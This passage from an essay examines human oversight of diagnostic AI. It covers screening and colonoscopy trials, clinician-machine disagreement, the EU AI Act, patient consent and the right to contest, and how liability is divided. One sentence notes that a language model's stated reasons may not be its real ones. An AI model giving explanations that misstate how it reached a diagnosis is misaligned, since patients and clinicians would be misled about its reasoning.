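The MASAI trial tested that idea on a large scale in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* sets out this rule). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

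*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to the new method or the old one. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening failed to detect it. Sánchez gives the detection rate and the workload from an earlier report on the trial.

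| | Two radiologists, no AI | One or two radiologists, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | | 44% lower |

This trial is the best evidence that a health service can remove much of its human review without harming patients, at least for a narrow question. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them. It also had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

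Norwegian screening data suggest that having a radiologist read low-scoring scans makes screening safer. With the software version used in the Swedish MASAI trial, about 13% of the cancers found by screening were in scans that scored below 10, and a newer version reduced this to 6.5%. If the Swedish clinics had let the AI clear every scan below 10, they might have missed roughly 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, more than half of the extra cancers they found by using AI. A clinic could miss fewer by setting a lower cut-off, but its radiologists would have more scans to read.

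### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer can catch errors only while she can still do the work herself. In colonoscopy, software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats the drop as an early signal, because the patients may have changed between the two periods.

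A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
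| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The Norwegian study is larger and followed the same doctors through all three periods, but it wasn't randomised either, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last period.

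The Polish study covered six months and the Norwegian one about three and a half years, whereas a physician might sign off on drafts for decades. Doctors who train alongside such a system may also never acquire the skill, which neither study could detect. The fear that reviewers will lose their skill is reasonable but so far unproven. A clinic could test for skill loss by having its reviewers regularly diagnose some patients without the system.

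### When the clinician and the machine disagree

Any rule for sign-off must cover what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the system. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses an invented case to examine three proposals. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, damaged kidneys and a history of bleeding from the gut. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinner, but the doctor would rather wait and monitor the patient closely.

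One proposal is that the clinician should defer to the software, since it draws on more cases and more expert opinion than she can. But she might then be unable to explain the decision to the patient. The software may also not know that he had a bad experience with blood thinners and fears another bleed.

Another view is that the doctor should be free to overrule the system, especially when she can't verify its answer. This keeps the decision with the person who is accountable for it. The drawback appeared in the kidney trial, where doctors who relied on their own judgement left 93 correct suggestions unused.

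The philosophers Kempt and Nagel propose asking a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the machine. That would take a lot of doctors, because in the dermatology study the doctor and the program initially disagreed in at least 219 of the 736 cases (30%). In another 44 cases both were wrong, and where they had chosen the same wrong answer, no second doctor would have been asked.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that each proposal suits some cases, depending on what the disagreement is about. This is convincing for the patient with the clot. The doctor's estimates of the chances of a larger clot and of a serious bleed may match the software's, and their recommendations may differ only over which would be worse. The patient, not a second doctor, can settle that. If the disagreement is about whether the scan shows a clot at all, a second reader or another test would be more useful than the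 patient's opinion.

### What control requires beyond a signature

A physician can have the final say on every case and still have little control over what happens. If she has thirty seconds for each draft and doesn't know which illnesses the system tends to miss, her signature mostly records that she was there. "Meaningful human control" is the philosophers' name for what is missing. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, apply an account of it that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. It has two conditions:

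- **Tracking.** The whole arrangement of software, people and rules must respond to the reasons of the people it affects, and change when those reasons change.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved must understand what the system can and can't do, and know that she is morally responsible for its behaviour.

Suppose the man with the cough says that his brother has tuberculosis, but the system has nowhere to record this and the physician sees only its summary. She may sign the plan, but what he said could not have affected it, so tracking fails. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that this also wrongs the patient by treating what he knows as if it didn't count.

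Neither condition strictly requires sign-off, and both allow developers, managers, doctors and patients to share control. A clinic could in principle meet both with an autonomous system that responded to what patients told it, provided a named person understood its weaknesses and had the power to stop it. The account is less helpful on how much understanding or responsiveness is enough, so a regulator would still have to turn it into requirements an inspector can check.

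### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes such an attempt. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
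- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It requires human confirmation of each result, by two people, only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. An autonomous diagnostic system could therefore comply without a person approving every diagnosis, if somebody monitored it and could step in.

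These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

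The evidence suggests that people can do some of what Article 14 requires. They can stop a system and reverse its output, though they often reverse the wrong ones. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard than the law implies, since the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI critically and wrong advice still misled them. A doctor who sees one case at a time has almost no chance of noticing that a system is behaving unexpectedly, as the sepsis alerts showed. Hospitals would do better to give that duty to a team with data on all the patients. Article 14 covers what overseers can do but sets no standard for how well they do it, so a developer could meet every requirement without showing that human oversight makes the decisions safer.

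### A trial of sign-off itself

To find out whether sign-off protects patients, researchers would have to compare the same system with and without it. They could randomly assign patients to three groups. In the first, the system would decide alone and escalate low-confidence cases. In the second, a physician would sign off on every decision at the pace of an ordinary working day. The third group would see a physician who worked without the system. Independent researchers would count serious missed illnesses and needless treatments over the following months.

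Suppose the system alone missed 10 serious illnesses per 1,000 patients and sign-off reduced that to 7. A trial would need about 15,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MASAI had about 53,000 in each group, so a trial of this size is feasible. It would be ethical only for complaints on which the system had already done well under sign-off, and an outside committee would need the power to stop it early.

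The researchers should also keep the system's original draft in every case, so they can see which of the reviewers' changes helped and which did harm. Running the trial for at least two years would show whether reviewers caught fewer errors as they got used to the system.

If sign-off prevented serious harm, there would be a strong case for requiring it, even if reviewers also made some minor decisions worse. If it made no difference, or made things worse, the physicians' hours would be better spent on patients who now see nobody. The effect might also vary between patients. If reviewers prevented most of the harm among people with several illnesses but almost none among healthy young adults, a clinic could keep sign-off for the first group and rely on supervision for everyone else.

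## What a patient's consent can authorise, and who answers for errors

Some patients won't want to wait for a trial like that. If the man with the cough would rather have a machine diagnose him, and accepts that it may be wrong, he can fairly ask why anyone should stop him.

A competent adult may choose his doctor, ignore her advice or see a herbalist instead. In most countries he may refuse treatment even if he will die without it, and he doesn't need a good reason. It would be odd if he could turn down the best doctor in the city but not take the advice of a machine that diagnoses coughs better than his GP.

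The argument from consent is strong when the patient only wants advice. People have always asked friends and neighbours about their symptoms, and a law against asking a machine would be intrusive and hard to enforce. The argument is weaker for tests and drugs, because other people have to supply them, and a right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to demand it. Consent also doesn't make the system safer. Regulators refuse to approve some drugs that patients would gladly take, because a patient can't find out for himself whether a drug works. He also can't find out how often a diagnostic system misses cancer, so someone else has to measure that risk before he can decide whether to accept it.

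### Agreeing to something nobody can describe

To consent, a patient needs some understanding of what he is agreeing to. If he lets software report whether his X-ray is normal, the clinic can tell him what the software looks for, how often it is wrong and what happens next. But if he lets a system "find out what is wrong and deal with it", nobody can tell him in advance which tests or drugs he is accepting, because those depend on what the system finds.

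A patient who visits his GP doesn't know everything that will follow either, so doctors ask for consent again as care proceeds. By turning up, he agrees to some questions and a stethoscope. His GP asks before she takes blood, and a surgeon must explain the important risks before removing part of a lung. The UK Supreme Court set out that duty in 2015 in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. An automated system could also ask at each step, and would have more time for his questions. The patient's uncertainty is therefore an objection to relying on a single signature for everything to come, whether a doctor or an automated system is treating him.

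A patient knows roughly what a doctor is, and he can assume that she will notice if he is struggling to breathe. He may unknowingly assume the same of a system that only reads what he types. A good consent form for such a system would devote less space to how it works and more to what it would miss that a doctor would notice.

Another objection is that patients with no alternative may not be consenting freely. A woman in a village without a doctor, for example, may accept the software because she would otherwise get no diagnosis. But many patients have only one doctor within reach, and we still treat their consent as valid. If the software leaves her better off, her lack of options is a poor reason to take it away.

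Her consent is weak evidence of the software's quality, because she has few alternatives and might accept a bad system as readily as a good one. A city clinic, by contrast, has to satisfy patients who could go elsewhere. Regulators should therefore check the software most carefully where patients have the least choice. Her consent would also be a poor excuse for a government that had closed her clinic and sent the software instead.

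### Decisions that nobody can explain

A system may be right more often than any doctor but unable to give its reasons. One argument holds that relying on such a system fails to respect patients even when the diagnosis is correct, because they can't question the result or tell whether it reflects what matters to them. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows the machine and the patient follows the doctor. Explanations also have practical value. Research led by Robin DiMatteo in 1993 found that patients were more likely to stick to treatment if their doctors answered all their questions.

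London's lithium example, the usual reply, leaves out a difference between prescribing a drug and relying on unexplained software. A doctor who prescribes lithium can tell her patient what the trials found, what kind of people took part and why she thinks he resembles them. If she relies on unexplained software, she may not know which facts about him led to its recommendation, so she can't tell whether an error in his record affected it.

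A better reply is that respect depends on what the patient wants. Suppose he can choose between an unexplained diagnosis that is right 90% of the time and an explained one that is right 80% of the time. Many people would choose the first, especially if they were gravely ill, and forcing the second on them would hardly be respectful. The argument supports telling patients about this trade-off more than it supports banning opaque systems. A language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so a patient who chooses one for its explanations may be misled about how it reached his diagnosis.

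### Rights to contest and to refuse

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed several rights for patients, starting from the right to contest certain automated decisions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that this right is of no use to patients unless they can get the information they need to exercise it. They list 13 items of information in four groups. The examples in the table are invented.

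| What the patient may contest | What he may ask | Example with the coughing man |
|---|---|---|
| The use of his data | Which kinds of data the system used, and where they came from | His record lists a drug he no longer takes |
| Bias | What data the developers used for training, who labelled them, and which biases anyone tested for | The training films came mostly from younger people |
| Performance | How accurate the system is, how anyone measured this, which facts mattered most, what the alternatives were, and what would reopen the diagnosis | The system never considered his blood pressure pill |
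| The division of labour | What the system did, what the staff did, and who is responsible | No doctor looked at his X-ray |

A clinic would have to tell every patient that AI had played a part, but it would have to give the rest of the information only to those who contested the result. Nobody would have to trace the model's calculations, so the right to contest shouldn't force developers to use simpler, less accurate models. Ploug and Holm also want patients to have a similar right against human doctors, whose reasoning nobody can fully reconstruct either.

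The maker of a narrow system could answer most of these questions on one page, but some become very hard to answer when the system's mandate is open-ended. There may be no figure for the system's accuracy on three-week coughs in men who take this man's combination of pills. If the product runs on another company's language model, its maker may not know what data that model was trained on.

Ploug and Holm have also defended a right to refuse AI diagnosis altogether and be diagnosed by a physician instead. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they justify it mainly as a political right, which lets people act on their concerns about AI's role in society. Such a right would need limits, because a patient who insists on a radiologist uses time that the radiologist could have spent on someone else.

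Ploug and Holm concede that the right to refuse protects patients poorly. A patient who refuses can avoid a wrong diagnosis but doesn't get the error corrected, and he loses whatever benefit the system offers. As systems improve, more people will probably give up the right in exchange for that benefit, and they may come to consent out of habit. Ploug and Holm would therefore add a right to an independent second opinion, possibly from another AI system. This is a sensible addition if the two systems tend to make different mistakes. Two products built on the same language model might make the same wrong diagnosis, and the patient would then be more confident in it.

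### Can a patient object to the method?

The law is clearer about treatment than about analysis. For *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023), Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues held workshops with 31 people, including pathologists, developers and patients' representatives. Participants discussed a test in which patients swallow a sponge on a string to collect cells from the gullet, and software helps to look for changes that can lead to cancer. In England, patients may refuse to swallow the sponge for any reason. If they swallow it but want a human to read the slides, their position is uncertain, because patients have no general right to decide how a laboratory processes their samples. One participant said, "The NHS is not designed for choice." Pathologists don't currently tell patients how they process slides, and some participants saw no reason to treat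 AI differently.

Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricted solely automated decisions that significantly affected people, and gave them a right to human intervention. Redrup Hill and colleagues found it unclear whether a report from diagnostic software counted as a "decision". The EU's Court of Justice later ruled, in 2023, that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. That suggests a diagnostic score could be one too, at least in the EU. Britain rewrote its rules in 2025 but kept tighter limits on automated decisions that use health data.

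Hannah van Kolfschooten notes, in an abstract in Law Centre for Health and Life's *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (2024), that patients' traditional rights do not include a specific right to avoid automated medical decisions. A patient who objects to such a decision may therefore have a stronger case under data protection law than under traditional patients' rights.

### Patients who don't know that a machine decided

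Patients can't contest or refuse a machine's decision if they think a person made it. Brown and Yamoah report that people screened for tuberculosis in Tanzania are not told that software read their X-rays or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human check. In Zambia, researchers showed that software could detect tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease accurately, but their studies did not establish whether patients knew about the software or had agreed to its use. A Ghanaian who describes her symptoms to a chatbot may be unable to tell from the screen that an AI system is assessing her. Some patients, particularly in cities, may guess, but Brown and Yamoah object that a patient's protection then depends on whether she happens to know.

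They propose three minimum requirements:

- **Disclosure.** Patients should hear in plain words, in their own language, that a computer analysed their data and that they may ask for a human review. A sentence from a health worker would be better than a long form.
- **Human override.** A patient or clinician must be able to get a professional to review the output before anyone acts on it.
- **Suitable explanations.** Clinicians should get technical detail, and patients a simple account of what the system found and why.

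Disclosure is easy, and there seems to be no good reason to withhold it. Human override is much harder to provide, since clinics use the software because they have nobody to read the films. A health ministry could send disputed films to a radiologist elsewhere, but a patient with tuberculosis might infect others while waiting. Brown and Yamoah present their principles as hypotheses, and no systematic study has yet shown what patients in the region understand about these systems.

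### When consent alone doesn't settle the matter

A parent who lets an unproven system diagnose her takes a risk with her own health. She has less freedom to let it diagnose her daughter, because parents must decide in the child's interests. In England, a child under 16 can consent for herself if she is mature enough to understand what a doctor proposes. She might well understand a proposal to treat her acne with a cream, but not one to give an automated system open-ended authority to diagnose her.

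An unconscious emergency patient can't consent, but doctors may give him urgent treatment because it is in his interests. A hospital that used a machine would therefore have to show that the machine served him at least as well as the care otherwise available. There is also no time for an ordinary second opinion. Ploug and Holm suggest that a second AI system could be especially useful here, because automation bias is more likely when doctors are in a hurry.

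With infectious disease, other people share the risk without having agreed to it, so a public health authority has to decide how many missed cases are tolerable. False positives matter too, because many countries can isolate infectious people against their will. A patient's claim to a human review is strongest when a machine's output could lead to his confinement.

Controlled drugs, such as opioids, are another exception. The law restricts them partly to protect patients from addiction and partly to stop people from reselling them, and a patient's consent can't override either purpose. A dealer could easily deceive a system that accepted whatever patients typed. American prescribers need a federal registration to prescribe these drugs, and Utah's pilots exclude them.

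### Tracing one missed diagnosis

Suppose software reports the coughing man's X-ray as normal although it shows a small tumour, and no radiologist looks at it. His GP sees the result and tells him to come back if he gets worse. Eight months later, a hospital finds lung cancer that has spread. He agreed to let software read his X-ray, but not to go without compensation if it made a mistake, so he looks for someone to sue.

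**The clinician.** He would have to show that his GP fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and that this harmed him. If he had told her he was losing weight, she may have been negligent in not ordering a CT scan. If he had only a cough, relying on the report was probably reasonable. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme from legal scholars in which a doctor risks liability in only two of eight situations.

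| The software recommends | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, correctly | No harm | Harm, possible liability |
| Standard care, wrongly | Harm, probably no liability | No harm |
| Unusual care, correctly | No harm | Harm, probably no liability |
| Unusual care, wrongly | Harm, possible liability | No harm |

Simulated jurors often excused the doctor in the bottom row, which would leave only the top row as a serious danger. A doctor who wanted above all to avoid lawsuits would always give standard care, even when the software had found something better. Standards also change, and *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors could face claims for ignoring AI once it becomes standard.

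A clinic, as an employer, generally answers for its staff's negligence. It could also be negligent itself if it used the software on patients the maker had not intended it for, or failed to install a safety update.

Saenz and colleagues explain that the maker of diagnostic software could be negligent if, for example, it tested the software on the same images it used for training. It could also be in breach of its contract with the clinic if the software performed worse than promised. It might also face product liability, although American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

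The man's claims against his GP, the clinic and the maker may all still fail, because all three may have acted reasonably. Even good software wrongly clears some films when its makers have tested it properly and the clinic has followed the instructions. If his claims fail, he bears the whole loss from an error that everyone expected to happen to some patient.

### Three rules and the incentive to widen

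The choice of rule also affects how much authority companies will seek for their systems. In an invented example, a maker could change a threshold so that its software clears twice as many X-rays. This would earn it an extra $1 million a year but cause 10 more misses that each do $200,000 of harm.

| Who pays for the extra misses | Cost to the maker | Maker's net result |
|---|---|---|
| The physician of record | Nothing | Gains $1 million |
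| The physician and the maker equally | $1 million | Breaks even |
| The maker, and every patient claims | $2 million | Loses $1 million |
| The maker, but one patient in four claims successfully | $500,000 | Gains $500,000 |

One option is to make a physician of record answer for every decision. The patient then knows whom to sue, and doctors already carry insurance. But the maker gains when its system is given more authority, while the doctor carries the risk. She can refuse to sign, which restrains the maker to some extent, but an employed doctor may have little say over what her hospital buys. The rule is weaker still if the state shields the doctor from liability, as Utah partly does.

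One approach moves liability to the developer as the software's autonomy grows. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* gives the simplest version, in which clinicians are liable for software that assists them and developers for software that works alone. According to Dattani, Bressman's licensing proposal would leave responsibility for high-risk functions with the supervising clinician and institution, but make developers responsible, even for malpractice, once a model has some autonomy over lower-risk functions. Insurers could then tell whose risk they were pricing. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* notes that EU law doesn't scale liability with autonomy, although the European Parliament favoured the idea in 2017.

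This rule makes a company more careful about removing sign-off, but much less careful about widening the range of questions its system answers while a clinician still signs. It also rewards companies for keeping a clinician in name only. A court could reduce the problem by considering how much time and information the clinician had, rather than whether the maker called its product an assistant.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who created IDx-DR, argues that the maker should bear full responsibility for the system's performance within its intended use. In his view, a primary care doctor who uses it has outsourced the eye examination and shouldn't be liable for the result. "You're liable for your medical decisions, and rightfully so," he says in Robeznieks, *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, but he considers this decision the company's. *Lessons Learned About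 Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, includes the creator's acceptance of liability in its definition of autonomous AI. His company bought insurance to cover injured patients, according to the trade magazine ITN.

The promise helps sell the product, since doctors are more willing to use a system if they don't have to pay for its mistakes. It would also be expensive to keep if the product were bad, which is a reason to take it seriously. But it may cover less than patients expect. Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, note that makers may try to cap what they owe a hospital. A maker could also accept responsibility for its system's performance but deny that one missed patient shows poor performance. After all, the FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it would miss some cases.

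Of the three, this rule gives a maker the strongest reason to widen a mandate only as fast as its evidence allows, because each new question the system answers adds to the claims the maker may face. But the rule may also lead a company to define the intended use so narrowly that many ordinary patients fall outside it, leaving the clinics that treat them to carry the risk alone. It may also discourage worthwhile expansions. If clearing more X-rays in the example also brought earlier treatment worth $3 million to other patients, the change would do more good than harm, but the maker would still lose $1 million. An open-ended mandate is the hardest case because the intended use has no limits. The maker would have to answer for every illness or, like the companies behind consumer chatbots, say that its product isn't for diagnosis.

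None of the three rules necessarily helps the man whose missed tumour was an expected error. In 2019, *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* suggested that AI companies contribute to a shared fund that would pay fixed sums for proven harm. He would get his money sooner, but the fund would have to charge more to companies whose systems caused more harm, so that they still had a reason to take care.

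### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes closest to the third rule. It treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The man would have to prove that the software was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but several provisions would help him:

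- **Evidence.** Once his claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant records. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The maker can try to rebut this.
- **Other people's mistakes.** The maker can't pay him less because his GP was also at fault.
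- **Updates.** The maker answers for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply a safety update, while it controls the software.
- **Components.** A company that supplies a defective language model can be liable alongside the company that built the medical product. A hospital that substantially modifies the software can become its manufacturer in law.
- **Contracts.** Terms of service can't limit what the maker owes him.

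He could still lose, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a test that never misses a tumour. Courts will have to decide whether an error within the published rate can count as a defect. They may consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to prevent it, which could help patients whom screening software wrongly cleared.

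The directive makes a maker liable for a defect whether or not anyone signed, so companies have much less to gain from keeping a clinician in name only. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use a product, so a label saying "not for diagnosis" may not protect a company whose customers plainly use it for that. Both provisions should make companies more cautious about wide mandates. One defence works in the opposite direction, because a maker escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and an open-ended system is more likely than a narrow one to fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Finland will not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

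Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. When the law firm Reed Smith counted in the summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A patient generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian harmed by new software in the meantime may have to rely on the older law.
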